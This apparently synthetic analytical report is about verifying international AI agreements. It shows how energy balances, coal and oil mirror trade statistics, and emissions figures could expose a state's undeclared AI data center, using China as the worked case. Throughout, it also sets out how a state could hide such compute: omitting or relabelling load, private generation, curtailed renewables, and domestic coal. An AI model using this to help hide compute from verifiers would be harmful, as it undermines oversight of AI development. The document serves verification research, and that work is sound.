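# Cross-checking a state's energy accounts to expose hidden electricity use

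## Why a false electricity figure affects other records

Cross-checking energy accounts means comparing a country's electricity figures with other records that should agree with them, such as records of the coal its power plants burned, the gas it imported or the transformers it bought. Statistical offices do this to find mistakes. A verifier, a government or international body that checks whether states keep to an agreement, could do it to look for a large AI data center that a state is running but has not declared. Several researchers have proposed agreements that would limit the most advanced AI development, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes detecting undeclared facilities, or "dark compute", as a critical challenge for such agreements.

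AI data centers hold thousands of specialised chips that run day and night, so an accurate meter reading would expose a large one. But in many countries the state owns the utility that holds the meter data, and almost any state can put pressure on a utility it doesn't own. A state that is willing to hide a data center is presumably also willing to falsify its electricity records. The electricity that it leaves out of its records, or records as something else, is called the hidden load, and the state has the best information about it.

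### Power, energy and the energy balance

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW, one million watts) or gigawatts (GW, one thousand MW). Energy is power multiplied by time. A 1 MW load that runs for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh), and a million MWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh). People usually describe data centers in MW or GW, while national statistics report TWh per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh per year.

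Researchers often measure the size of an AI data center in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as the average American home, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The servers around the chips also need power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which comes to 1.1 TWh over a year.

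An energy balance is a table with a column for each fuel and one for electricity, showing where a country's supply came from and where it went. The upper rows give production, imports, exports and changes in stocks, and the lower rows give consumption by power plants, factories, households and other users. For electricity, generation plus imports minus exports should equal total consumption plus grid losses. In practice the two sides never match exactly, and statisticians record the gap as the statistical difference. A coal-fired power plant appears twice, as a user in the coal column and as a supplier in the electricity column. The two entries are linked because a plant of a given efficiency needs a certain amount of coal for each MWh it generates.

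A verifier usually cannot look up data centers in such a table, because it includes them in a broad row for commercial and public services. Their total consumption is uncertain even for countries that report honestly. *Building accurate energy use statistics for data centers* (2026) cites estimates of worldwide data center consumption in 2020 that range from 196 to 1,200 TWh.

### Omission and relabelling

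A state can falsify the balance in two basic ways. Suppose it runs a hidden 500 MW data center, which uses about 4.4 TWh a year.

To hide the load by omission, the state leaves the data center out of its count of electricity users and subtracts 4.4 TWh from the generation it reports. But its power plants still burned fuel to generate that electricity, and someone mined or shipped the fuel.

Relabelling keeps the totals true but assigns the hidden load to another user or to losses. The state reports all of its generation and books the 4.4 TWh to, say, an aluminium smelter. Smelting takes roughly 14 MWh per tonne, so the smelter would have to account for about 300,000 tonnes of metal it never made. A more careful state would pick a user with no countable product, such as offices. According to AlphaGalileo's research press release *Inconsistent Data Center Energy Estimates Spur New Statistical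 Governance Framework*, national and utility totals cannot separate data center loads from those of mixed-use commercial premises, which would help a state hide a data center's use this way.

In both cases the electricity column still adds up, because omission removes the same amount from each side and relabelling only moves an amount between users. A verifier who checks the electricity figures against each other will therefore find nothing unless the state has carelessly changed only one side, and will otherwise need evidence from records outside the column.

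### The records that touch electricity

Five families of records have some tie to electricity use. They differ a good deal in who holds them.

| Records | Tie to electricity | Who else may hold a record |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel imports | Gas and coal plants need fuel in proportion to the power they generate | Exporting countries, shipping firms, pipeline operators |
| Mining output | Domestic coal feeds domestic power plants | Often nobody outside the country |
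| Emissions inventories | Burning a fuel releases carbon dioxide in a known proportion | Outside scientists, where instruments can measure the emissions |
| Equipment trade | A new load needs transformers, cooling plant and chips, and often new turbines | Exporting countries and foreign manufacturers |
| Company filings | Utilities, miners and equipment makers report sales and costs | Auditors, lenders and foreign stock exchanges |

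The number of independent records matters more than the total number of records. A record is independent if someone outside the falsifying state's control keeps it or takes the measurements. If a country buys coal from Australia, its government can falsify its own customs figures, but doing so doesn't change Australia's record of the shipment.

A derived record is calculated from another record, so it reproduces any errors or false figures in the original. Officials calculate much of a national emissions inventory by multiplying the fuel that the country reports burning by a standard emission factor. If they understate the fuel, the inventory will be correspondingly low, and the two records will still agree. The International Energy Agency and the United Nations publish energy data for most countries, but they work largely from figures that national governments supply, so agreement between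 their data and a government's own records may not be independent evidence that the figures are correct.

### The claim about cost

The argument for cross-checking is that physics and bookkeeping tie the electricity figure to other records. A state that falsifies the figure must therefore also falsify the linked records, by amounts that fit together, and keep doing so for as long as the data center runs. This takes more agencies and more people, and some of the records are held abroad. Consistency checks would thus make deception harder even if the verifier never saw a meter.

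The need for accomplices is probably the greatest difficulty in falsifying the other records. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* about checks that a state could defeat individually. They class financial audits and documents from data center suppliers as supplementary because a state can forge them. But whistleblower programs make forgery harder, and trying to evade a weak check may trigger a stronger one. The same reasoning should apply to a customs office or a coal company ordered to change its books.

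The claim could fail for several reasons. Derived records take the state no extra work to falsify, since they change automatically when the source figure changes. A government with firm control of its ministries may find coordination easy. The mismatch may be smaller than the ordinary error in the statistics. And a data center that runs on hydropower has no fuel use to trace. How many records a state would have to change also depends on whether it omits the electricity use or relabels it.

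Scher and Thiergart want verification to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a prohibited AI training run take more than 100 times as long, because states might spend billions of dollars on subverting an agreement. They accept that weaker measures can still be useful in combination. Falsifying statistics is unlikely to cost nearly that much, so cross-checking is probably one of these weaker measures unless it leads the verifier to something else, such as a witness or a site to inspect.

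### What proposals for verifying AI agreements say about power data

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, listed energy monitoring among the methods that a state can use without the other side's permission. They described two ways to get the data, espionage and devices that measure grid activity, and suggested converting a site's energy use into an estimate of its computing. They also noted ways to evade this monitoring, for example by placing the data center inside a power plant. Their list included customs analysis as well, which would look for imports of chips and other components far beyond what declared facilities need.

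Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found power monitoring in five of the eight proposals they reviewed. Researchers disagree about how easily a verifier could obtain the data. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence sources and so easier to share. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an unwilling state. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider the grid itself strategically valuable. Detailed data could reveal the location of all the major loads to the verifier, whose questions could reveal how much foreign intelligence services already know.

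Part of this disagreement comes from the different kinds of data involved. A map of substations and large loads would help an enemy choose targets, but the annual totals in an energy balance would not help much, and many governments already publish them. Cross-checking at the national level can start from these totals, though they don't include any information about location.

The proposals are closer to agreement on how large a cluster must be for power monitoring to help. Scher and colleagues rate it as very useful to international verifiers for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and give it no rating at 1,000 or below. Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful even at 10,000, where the load is about 10 MW. The utility can see a load of that size, but it looks much like a paper mill, a chemical plant or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency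 mining sites in the country, some as large as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten see power data mainly as a complement to satellite and aerial images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power. On this view, a high reading is a reason to examine a building more closely but proves little by itself. Scher and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion. They suggest sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters in case a state has converted one into a data center, and these visits would test directly for relabelling.

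Scher and Thiergart list power grid analysis as an intelligence method, but they would rather track AI chips from the factory onward than search for data centers. Their main reason is that a state could spread a training run over many sites. Twenty clusters of 5,000 H100s would do the work of one cluster of 100,000, and each of the twenty would draw only about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. They add that the computing chips deliver per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing would need roughly a quarter of the power after three years.

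The first of these objections is weaker against national accounts than against a search for sites, because splitting the load does not reduce the country's total. Twenty 6 MW clusters still use about 1 TWh a year together. But China, for example, generates around 10,000 TWh a year, so the hidden load would be about 0.01% of the total. Efficiency gains make that share even smaller.

A state can also generate a site's power separately from the public grid, which Koopmanschap and Barten think makes concealment relatively straightforward at any scale. This would defeat a check of the utility's records, but not necessarily a check of fuel, since a private gas plant still burns gas. A military reactor would be harder to detect through fuel records because it needs no regular deliveries of gas or coal, and Scher and Thiergart note that American naval reactors produce from tens to the low hundreds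 of megawatts.

In their discussions of power data, none of these proposals explains in detail how to check a state's electricity figures against its fuel, mining, emissions, trade and company records. Scher and Thiergart describe "power accounting", in which an inspector compares a declared data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from its chips, but this works only at sites the verifier already knows about. Wasil and colleagues suggest cross-referencing financial data with customs information. Harack and colleagues come closest, proposing to use grid information to check for omissions in a state's list of data centers. A secure computation would combine the state's declarations with the verifier's estimates while keeping both sides' data private. They say the technique needs further study, and they do not include fuel or any other linked record.

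Wasil and colleagues also mention a precedent in which economists compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and used the discrepancies to suggest that the growth figures were exaggerated. The economists treated energy as the more trustworthy of the two official figures, so a verifier who suspects the electricity figure needs a different record to check it against.

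## Drawing up the linked accounts and tracing one hidden gigawatt through them

The UN Statistics Division's *International Recommendations for Energy Statistics* sets out a standard energy balance that a verifier can use for these accounts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses a compatible format, and governments already fill in most of the rows. The verifier connects the columns for coal, gas and electricity, converts them into common units, and notes beside each figure who measured it.

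### The rows of the balance

The standard balance has supply rows at the top, final users at the bottom, and a middle block for what happens to energy in power plants, refineries and the grid. The table below leaves out two minor rows, one for fuel supplied to international ships and aircraft and one for products that compilers reclassify.

| Row | What compilers enter | What a coal-powered data center adds |
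|---|---|---|
| Production | Fuels extracted, plus hydro, nuclear, wind and solar energy | Coal mined for its power |
| Imports and exports | Fuel and electricity crossing the border | Any coal bought abroad |
| Stock changes | Closing stocks minus opening stocks | Coal drawn from stockpiles |
| Statistical difference | Total supply minus total use | Nothing, if the other entries agree |
| Transformation | Fuel going into power plants (negative) and electricity coming out (positive) | Coal burned and power generated |
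| Own use | Energy that power plants, mines and refineries consume themselves | A little more |
| Losses | Energy lost in transmission and distribution, including theft | A little more |
| Final consumption | Use by industry, transport, households, services and others | The data center's own use |

Compilers calculate a stock change as closing stock minus opening stock, so a build-up is positive, but the stock row in published balances shows it with the opposite sign. A verifier who misreads the sign will misstate supply by twice the change.

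Some rows rest on much better data than others. Mines and ports weigh coal and utilities meter electricity, but the UN Statistics Division acknowledges that countries often struggle to get satisfactory figures for stocks held by final users. The IEA's *World Energy Balances* (2025) lists military use in a row called "not elsewhere specified", along with any other use for which a country has no separate figure. A data center on a military base would probably end up there. The IEA now codes its figures to distinguish observed values from its own estimates, although the detailed codes start only with 2019 for countries outside the OECD that do not send it annual questionnaires. The verifier can use these codes to quickly find entries that nobody measured.

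The UN Statistics Division's *What we can learn from an energy balance* (2019) includes a small example, the 2015 balance of an unnamed country. In its electricity column, production of 12,611 terajoules (TJ) plus imports of 6,329 minus exports of 11 gives a supply of 18,929 TJ, or 5.3 TWh at 3,600 TJ per TWh. Losses take 4,734 TJ, a quarter of the total. The statistical difference is 29 TJ, less than a steady 1 MW load would use in a year. In the coal column the difference is exactly zero. Separate measurements rarely agree that well, so a compiler probably calculated one of the coal entries by subtracting the others. Filling gaps is normal practice, and the UN recommends it to keep the balance complete, but an entry calculated this way can't be used to find errors in the entries it came from.

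Compilers also draw up a separate balance for each fuel in its own unit, such as tonnes of coal, and a verifier should do the same before converting anything into energy. If the tonnes balance but the terajoules don't, the conversion factor is probably wrong. If the tonnes don't balance, someone has miscounted or misreported the coal.

### The equations that link the columns

Four equations tie the columns together:

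- Electricity: generation + imports − exports = own use + grid losses + use by all sectors
- Fuel burned: fuel burned = generation × fuel needed per kWh
- Fuel supply: fuel supply = fuel burned + other uses of the fuel
- Emissions: emissions = fuel burned × emission factor

The verifier writes the last three separately for coal, gas and oil. Fuel supply means production plus imports, minus exports and any build-up of stocks.

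If a state omits a hidden load of H kWh from its accounts, the electricity equation still balances but the others do not. The fuel equation predicts too little coal, by H multiplied by the fuel needed per kWh. If the state reports its coal honestly, its power plants will seem to burn more coal per kWh than they really do. The same tonnage appears as an excess in the supply equation and, multiplied by the emission factor, as unexplained carbon dioxide.

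Relabelling leaves all four equations intact, because none of them constrains how consumption is divided between sectors.

Statistical offices already use balances in a similar way to find mistakes. The UK government's *Energy balance methodology note* lists calculating conversion efficiencies among the purposes of a balance. The IEA's *Understanding and using the energy balance* treats large statistical differences, unusually large conversion losses and apparent energy gains, where power plants seem to produce more energy than they take in, as signs of bad data. Omitting some of the electricity they generate makes plants look slightly wasteful instead, which is much easier to mistake for the ordinary inefficiency of an old power station.

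### How well the coefficients are known

The fuel needed per kWh depends on the plant's efficiency and the energy in each tonne of coal. Efficiency changes slowly. In China, coal use per kWh of thermal power fell by 0.9% between 2021 and 2025, according to China Information News (2026), the national statistics bureau's newspaper. At China's scale, that is still about 27 million tonnes of coal a year, enough to supply more than 6 GW of data centers.

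That 0.9% refers to standard coal, an accounting unit fixed at 29.3 gigajoules (GJ) per tonne. Real coal usually contains less energy, and the amount varies by mine and grade. The IEA therefore keeps separate energy values for coal that a country mines, imports, exports, burns in power plants and burns in industry. China's average in 2025 was roughly 17.4 GJ per tonne, calculated by dividing the energy supplied by coal by the tonnes mined and imported, ignoring exports and stock changes. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives total energy use equal to 6.17 billion tonnes of standard coal, 51.4% of it from coal, and 4.85 billion tonnes of actual coal mined. Enerdata's *China's electricity demand rose by 5% in 2025* gives coal imports of about 490 million tonnes.

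The communiqué reports that coal use per kWh did not change in 2025 but does not give the level, so the verifier has to estimate it. *能源保供与绿色转型同向发力* (Kang, 2026) reports that China's main power plants held 220 million tonnes of coal in late January 2026, enough for 26 days, so they were burning about 8.5 million tonnes a day. The larger electricity producers generated 27.7 TWh a day in December (National Bureau of Statistics of China, 2026). About 65% of their output over the whole year was thermal, which in China means mostly coal. Dividing the daily coal use by the daily thermal output gives about 0.47 kg per kWh.

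The 0.47 kg figure could easily be 10% out. The coal and electricity data cover different months and slightly different groups of plants, some of the thermal power came from gas, and many plants also burn coal in winter to supply heat. If the coal holds 17.4 GJ per tonne, the figure implies that the plants turn about 44% of its energy into electricity. That is high for a national average, which suggests that power plants burn coal with more energy per tonne than other users do, or that 0.47 kg is a little low.

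The coefficient may also start to change faster. Chinese officials expect coal plants to shift from being the main source of power to supporting a flexible grid, according to Carbon Brief's *Rush for new coal in China hits record high in 2025*. Plants that run at part load, or stop and start often, generally burn more fuel for each kWh. A verifier using last year's coefficient would then find more coal burned than reported generation explains, even though nobody was hiding anything.

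Coal's other uses are harder to estimate than power generation because they are so varied. Steelworks turn coal into coke, chemical plants use it as a raw material, and cement kilns and district heating burn it. Agora Energy China's *China's energy transition and climate status report 2026* (2026) finds that in 2025 output fell in coal power, steel and building materials, which together use 68% of the country's coal, but grew in coking and chemicals. A shift like this changes the supply equation even if power generation stays the same.

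Low-grade coal contains less carbon and less energy per tonne, so the carbon released per unit of energy varies much less than the carbon per tonne. ITK's *China*, an analyst's note, puts the emissions from 1.4 million GWh of Chinese coal power at about 1.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which gives an emission factor of 0.79 kg per kWh. Both inputs are rounded, so the factor is rough, but it fits the coal estimate. Together they imply 1.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of coal. Pure carbon would give 3.67 tonnes, so the coal would be about 46% carbon by weight, which is plausible for low-grade fuel.

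Definitions can also change. Agora found three different figures for the fall in China's emissions per unit of GDP between 2021 and 2025: 12.4% from the official yearly changes, 17.7% from the national planning commission and 14.3% from its own calculation. The government had revised its accounting method without publishing a detailed reconciliation of the two versions. A verifier has to recalculate earlier years using the new method before interpreting a jump in the figures.

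### One gigawatt on coal power in China

Before working out any shares, the verifier has to choose national totals that cover the same things. China's statistics bureau put 2025 generation at about 9,720 TWh in January 2026, then at 10,575 TWh in its February communiqué. According to Reuters' *China's Record Power Use Met by More Renewables, Less Coal* (2026), the January figure leaves out smaller wind and solar producers because the survey covers only companies above a minimum revenue. The gap between the two totals equals the output of about 98 GW running all year, so mixing them up would create an error much larger than any hidden data center's use. The table uses the consumption figure of 10,368 TWh from China Information News' *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026).

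In the table, Mt means million tonnes and the percentages are shares of the national figures in the last column.

| | 100 MW | 1 GW | 10 GW | National figure, 2025 unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 0.88 TWh (0.008%) | 8.76 TWh (0.08%) | 87.6 TWh (0.8%) | 10,368 TWh consumed |
| Coal per year | 0.41 Mt (0.008%) | 4.1 Mt (0.08%) | 41 Mt (0.8%) | 5,340 Mt mined and imported |
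| Carbon dioxide per year | 0.69 Mt (0.008%) | 6.9 Mt (0.08%) | 69 Mt (0.8%) | About 8,900 Mt from all coal |
| AI chips (H100s) | 77,000 (0.16%) | 770,000 (1.6%) | 7.7 million (16%) | 5.97 million servers made, counted as if each held eight chips |
| Transformer capacity at each voltage step | 100 MVA (0.007%) | 1,000 MVA (0.07%) | 10,000 MVA (0.7%) | 1,433 GW record winter load, January 2026 |
| Electricity bill per year | 0.33 billion yuan (0.0002%) | 3.3 billion yuan (0.002%) | 33 billion yuan (0.02%) | GDP of 140,188 billion yuan |

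The coal row is the electricity multiplied by 0.47 kg per kWh, and the carbon dioxide row is the electricity multiplied by 0.79 kg per kWh. Neither includes the power plant's own use or grid losses, which would add several percent. The national emissions figure is derived by applying the same emissions factor to all the coal China mined and imported, so the carbon dioxide share has to equal the coal share.

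The chip row uses Scher and Thiergart's estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. It compares the chips with the servers that Chinese factories made in a year, because the statistics bureau publishes no count of AI chips. The comparison is loose because a state would buy the chips over several years, and some of them abroad, while most of those 5.97 million servers were ordinary machines without AI chips. Even so, 1 GW stands out more in a year of server production, where its share is about twenty times larger than in a year of electricity or coal.

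Transformer capacity is measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and a load of 1 MW needs at least 1 MVA. Electricity passes through several voltage steps between a power plant and a chip, each with its own transformers, so a 1 GW site would need several times 1,000 MVA in total, not counting spares. The communiqué doesn't give national transformer capacity, so the record load that Kang reports is used in its place, as a minimum that the grid must be able to carry.

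The bill is calculated at 0.380 yuan per kWh, the average price buyers paid in Guangdong's power market in 2025 (Guangdong Power Exchange Center, 2026). At that year's average exchange rate, 1 GW costs about $470 million a year. Network charges would probably be added to this, and prices may be lower in inland provinces. Guangdong's price also fell by 14.2% in one year, so spending is a poor measure of how much electricity somebody bought.

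China's main power plants burn 4.1 million tonnes of coal in about twelve hours. The state also would not need to build a new plant. Its thermal plants ran for the equivalent of roughly 4,100 hours at full power in 2025, less than half the year, and generating another 8.76 TWh would add about six hours to that average. If the state left this generation out of its reports but reported the coal honestly, thermal plants would appear to burn 0.14% more coal per kWh.

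Sector figures narrow the comparison somewhat. Services used 1,994 TWh in 2025, so 1 GW is 0.44% of the sector's use and nearly 6% of its growth that year. Growth is the better comparison in the year a data center starts up, but it helps less afterwards because the load then stays the same from year to year.

### The same load on a smaller grid

The same hidden load is a larger share of a smaller total. Shanghai used 208.9 TWh in 2025, more than many countries use, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告* (2026). A 1 GW data center would use 4.2% of that, about fifty times its share of the national total, and a 100 MW one would use 0.4%. In the unnamed country from the UN's example, 100 MW would take 17% of the electricity supply. A 1 GW load would need 1.7 times the country's entire supply, so the government would first have to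 build new power plants or import lines, which are hard to miss.

Small grids, however, often import much of their power, which is a drawback for the verifier. Shanghai generated only 52.2% of the electricity it used. A hidden load there could run on power from another province, whose plants would burn the extra coal, so that coal would not appear in Shanghai's fuel records. The verifier would have to include the lines into the city in the electricity equation and ask the grid operators at the other end how much power they sent. When such lines cross a national border, the neighbouring country's meter readings provide an independent record.

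### Power sources other than coal

A different power source changes the fuel and emissions links but not the equipment links. The data center needs the same chips and almost the same transformers whatever generates its electricity.

Coal supplied 55% of China's electricity in 2025, according to *中国能源与排放趋势* (2026), a briefing by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. A 1 GW data center drawing on the average mix would account for about 2.3 million tonnes of that coal. However, the effect on the national accounts depends on which plants produce more because the data center is running. In China those are often coal plants, so the average mix is often the wrong measure.

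For the same reason, connecting a data center to a dam does not remove the link to coal if the dam also serves the public grid. Another plant has to replace the hydropower that the data center takes from other users. The same applies to renewable electricity bought through contracts. Agora reports that new data centers at China's national computing hubs must get at least 80% of their electricity from renewables, but a purchase contract alone does not show which power plant generated more.

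The coal link disappears if the electricity would otherwise have gone to waste. Grid operators often tell wind and solar farms to produce less than they could, which is called curtailment. CREA and the research group Global Energy Monitor (CREA and GEM 2026) estimate that China curtailed 360 TWh in the first half of 2026, including unreported curtailment, which is equivalent to a steady 83 GW. A hidden 1 GW data center could run on little more than 1% of that, although the data center would need batteries or another supply for calm nights.

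Curtailment is also difficult to check, because no meter records electricity that a wind farm could have produced but didn't. Agora reports that China used slightly less than 95% of its available wind and solar power in 2025. Based on that year's output, a 5% loss would be about 120 TWh. The estimate by CREA and GEM implies roughly 240 TWh for the first half of 2025 alone. Because these figures differ so much, a verifier could not use them to rule out a hidden load of several gigawatts.

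Published figures for wind and solar output may be estimates rather than measurements. *China Energy and Emissions Trends* (Qin and Hartono, 2026) estimates monthly wind and solar generation from installed capacity, expected running hours and the weather. It also divides thermal power between coal and gas by adjusting the previous year's mix. These methods work well for following trends, but the results can't reveal a wind or solar farm that secretly supplies a data center.

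With hydropower, the remaining physical link is water. A dam's output depends on the river's flow and the height of the drop. Outsiders can estimate both, but output varies with rainfall from year to year. Agora notes that droughts in Sichuan and Yunnan reduced hydropower and raised coal generation. In an ordinary year, 8.76 TWh is 0.6% of China's hydropower, much less than the weather can add or remove.

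A nuclear plant burns no fossil fuel and emits almost no carbon dioxide while running. Its entry in the supply rows usually provides no independent check either, since statisticians calculate the reactor's heat from the electricity it reports. But reactors are few and large, and they normally run almost continuously. Omitting 8.76 TWh would cut China's reported nuclear output by 1.8%, as if one large reactor had stood idle all year, and outsiders might notice that the reactor was running.

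On-site gas generation removes the utility's meter, the grid losses and the electricity bill, but leaves the gas purchases, emissions and turbines to check. The IEA classes businesses that generate power for their own use as autoproducers, but this helps only if the owner reports the plant. If the turbines convert half of the gas's energy into electricity, 1 GW needs about 63 million GJ of gas a year. Gas supplies only 8.7% of China's energy, so this would be 0.4% of the country's gas use, roughly five times the share of its coal use that the same load would require. A coal plant beside a mine would be harder to trace because its fuel might never travel by rail or pass through a port, leaving the mine's own output figures as the main record to check.

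## Checking fuel and emissions figures

Supplying a hidden gigawatt from coal plants takes about 4.1 million tonnes of coal a year. If the state imports that coal, a company abroad sold it and another country's customs office probably recorded the sale. Import records are therefore the most promising fuel records for a verifier. The verifier depends much more on what the state chooses to report when checking domestically mined coal, stockpiles and the official emissions inventory.

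### Comparing both sides of a shipment

Mirror statistics are a trading partner's records of the same shipments that a state reports as imports or exports. For example, to check China's coal imports from Indonesia, the verifier looks up Indonesia's recorded coal exports to China. The two figures rarely match, even when both customs offices are honest.

When the records are in money, shipping costs explain part of the gap between exporters' and importers' figures. Exporters normally value a cargo at the port where it leaves, while importers add freight and insurance, which can be a large share of the price for something as cheap and heavy as coal. A verifier can avoid this problem by comparing tonnes, though smaller discrepancies remain because coal gains or loses water on the way and surveyors usually estimate a bulk cargo's weight from how deep the ship sits.

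Timing causes another mismatch. A ship that leaves in late December arrives in January, so the two countries count its cargo in different years. On a 20-day route, about 5% of a year's trade is still at sea when the year ends. A similar amount arrives from the previous year, so the two errors mostly cancel unless trade is growing or shrinking quickly.

Re-exports are harder to correct for. If coal passes through a port in a third country, the exporter may record that country as the destination, while the importer records the country where the coal was mined. Their figures then disagree even though both offices followed their own rules. The two countries may also classify the same cargo differently, for example as lignite in one and ordinary steam coal in the other. Adding up all types of coal before comparing the figures removes most of the classification error, but it also hides any deliberate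 switch between types.

These errors matter because the verifier is looking for a small amount of coal. For China, 4.1 million tonnes is 0.8% of annual coal imports, or about one 75,000-tonne shipload a week, and innocent errors could easily produce a larger mismatch. For a country that imports only 20 million tonnes, it would be a fifth of the total, which would be hard to explain by shipping delays and moisture in the coal.

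The value of the check also depends on the trading partner. Australia has little reason to help another state hide a data center, but a close ally might agree to adjust its export figures. A state planning ahead could buy the extra coal from whichever supplier is most likely to cooperate.

### Missing imports from Hong Kong

Economists have used mirror statistics to find large-scale cheating. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, studied importers who evaded Chinese taxes on goods from Hong Kong, which keeps its own customs records. Importers had a reason to understate what they brought into China, but Hong Kong exporters had no such reason when reporting the same goods.

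Using 1998 data, Fisman and Wei calculated an "evasion gap" for each of 1,663 narrowly defined products, defined as the logarithm of the exports that Hong Kong reported minus the logarithm of the imports that China reported. They then tested whether the gap grew with the tax rate (tariff plus value-added tax). Their main estimate was 2.93, so each extra percentage point of tax widened the gap by about 3%. On that estimate, the ratio of reported exports to reported imports will be about 80% higher for a product taxed at 50% than for one taxed at 30%.

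The size of the gap alone would have misled Fisman and Wei. It was negative for the average product, because China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded in direct exports to China. Re-exports, goods from elsewhere that passed through Hong Kong, were the likely cause. They were worth more than five times as much as Hong Kong's own exports to China, and Chinese customs officers sometimes counted them as Hong Kong goods. Fisman and Wei could still detect evasion because the same tax applied to both kinds of goods, so nobody gained by misclassifying them and these errors should not vary with the tax rate.

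Fisman and Wei also found that importers often relabelled goods as similar products with a lower tax. In 1996 the tax on different types of furniture within a narrow category varied by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between recorded exports and imports was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types than for the least taxed. When China introduced uniform furniture rates in 1997, the difference fell to about 3%. After allowing for relabelling, they found no evidence that importers understated the total quantity of goods, presumably because relabelling a cargo is easier than hiding it.

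A verifier can borrow the idea of comparing gaps where there is a motive to misreport with gaps where there isn't. If the mismatch in power-station coal grows after a suspected data center opens, while the mismatch in coking coal for steelworks stays the same, shipping and timing errors are less likely to explain the growth. A verifier can't copy the whole design, because it relied on 1,663 products with different tax rates, and one hidden data center would affect perhaps one or two fuels. Even with that many products, the data were noisy. When Fisman and Wei averaged the gap at each of 42 tax rates, the rate explained only about a quarter of the remaining variation.

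### Crude oil labelled as Malaysian

A verifier can sometimes check import figures without the partner's trade records, because a country can't export more of its own oil than it produces. Chinese customs recorded imports of 1.3 million barrels a day of Malaysian crude in 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Where China Gets Its Oil* (2026). Malaysia produced 535,000 barrels a day in 2024. Even if it had sold every barrel to China, more than half of the recorded imports would have come from somewhere else.

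Most of this oil probably came from Iran, with some from Venezuela. The United States sanctions both countries' oil, so traders move it between ships off the Malaysian coast and change its stated origin. Chinese customs has recorded no Iranian crude since 2022. Kpler, a company that tracks tankers, estimated that China imported 1.38 million barrels a day from Iran in 2025 and 389,000 from Venezuela. The total of 1.77 million is not far above the 1.59 million that customs attributed to Malaysia and Indonesia.

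Indonesia appears in that sum because traders began declaring it as the origin of oil too. They told Reuters that some banks were rejecting documents that listed Malaysia as the origin, according to Baird Maritime's *Are surging Chinese imports of Indonesia oil rebranded Iranian crude?* Malaysia had also announced tighter enforcement against illegal transfers at sea. Chinese customs recorded 9.81 million tonnes of Indonesian crude from January to October 2025. Indonesia's own figures, which ran only to September, showed total exports of 1.7 million tonnes, of which about 25,000 tonnes went to China.

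The mirror statistics were essential here because checking imports against Indonesia's production would have missed the change at first. Over 2025, China recorded imports of 291,000 barrels a day from Indonesia, about half of what Indonesia produces. The recorded imports exceeded production only in some months. Iran International reported that they reached around 630,000 barrels a day in August 2025, against average output of 580,000 the year before.

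The latest figures by origin run to September 2026 and come from Chinese customs, as reported by Russian state media in Петров (2026), *Китай за 9 месяцев года нарастил импорт нефти из России на 18,3%*. The table converts them at 7.3 barrels per tonne. The March figures are from Reuters' *China’s March oil imports from Russia rise 14% y/y* (2026).

| Origin in Chinese customs data | 2025 | March 2026 | January–September 2026 | Country's own output, 2024 |
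|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 1,300,000 barrels a day | 1,210,000 | 680,000 | 535,000 |
| Indonesia | 291,000 barrels a day | 1,310,000 | 750,000 | 580,000 |

Both rows are still above the production limit, although the war on Iran has reduced the flow of oil through the Strait of Hormuz. *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (The National, 2026) cites Kpler's estimate that about 530,000 barrels a day of Iranian crude reached China through the strait in July and August 2026, 72% below the October 2024 peak. In the nine-month figures, at least about 315,000 barrels of oil a day are wrongly labelled. The real amount is probably much larger, since Indonesia and Malaysia use a lot of their own oil.

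This case is partly encouraging for a verifier because outsiders found the false labels with public data and some arithmetic. But the traders barely tried to make the figures plausible. They needed papers that a bank would accept, and they faced no penalty if the national totals didn't add up. A state trying to deceive a verifier would be more careful and would name a country of origin with production to spare. The practice has also continued for years since analysts first exposed it.

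The traders also falsified only the oil's origin. The oil still appeared in China's total crude imports, just as relabelled electricity still appears in total consumption. Someone hiding coal for a data center would more likely need to falsify the quantity. An analyst can't detect that from a production limit in the exporting country, but could detect it by tracking ships if they can estimate each cargo well enough.

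### Mines and stockpiles

Domestic coal has no foreign seller, so there are no mirror statistics to check it against. Generating a hidden gigawatt would take less than 0.1% of the coal that China mines. The verifier may have figures from the mining company, the railway and the provincial government, but the state can influence all three. Such figures don't always agree anyway. China's provincial and national coal figures have differed by far more than any data center would burn.

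Mine output can also change suddenly for genuine reasons. An explosion at a coal mine in Shanxi province in May 2026 led to the closure of 155 mines for safety checks. *China Energy and Emissions Trends – June 2026 snapshot* (Frost, Qin and Chien, 2026) reports that national coal output in June was 9.7% lower than a year before, while imports rose 29.5%. Output fell by about 40 million tonnes in that one month, roughly ten times the 4.1 million tonnes of coal needed to supply a hidden gigawatt for a year. An analyst would have to explain that fall before looking for the coal used to supply the hidden gigawatt.

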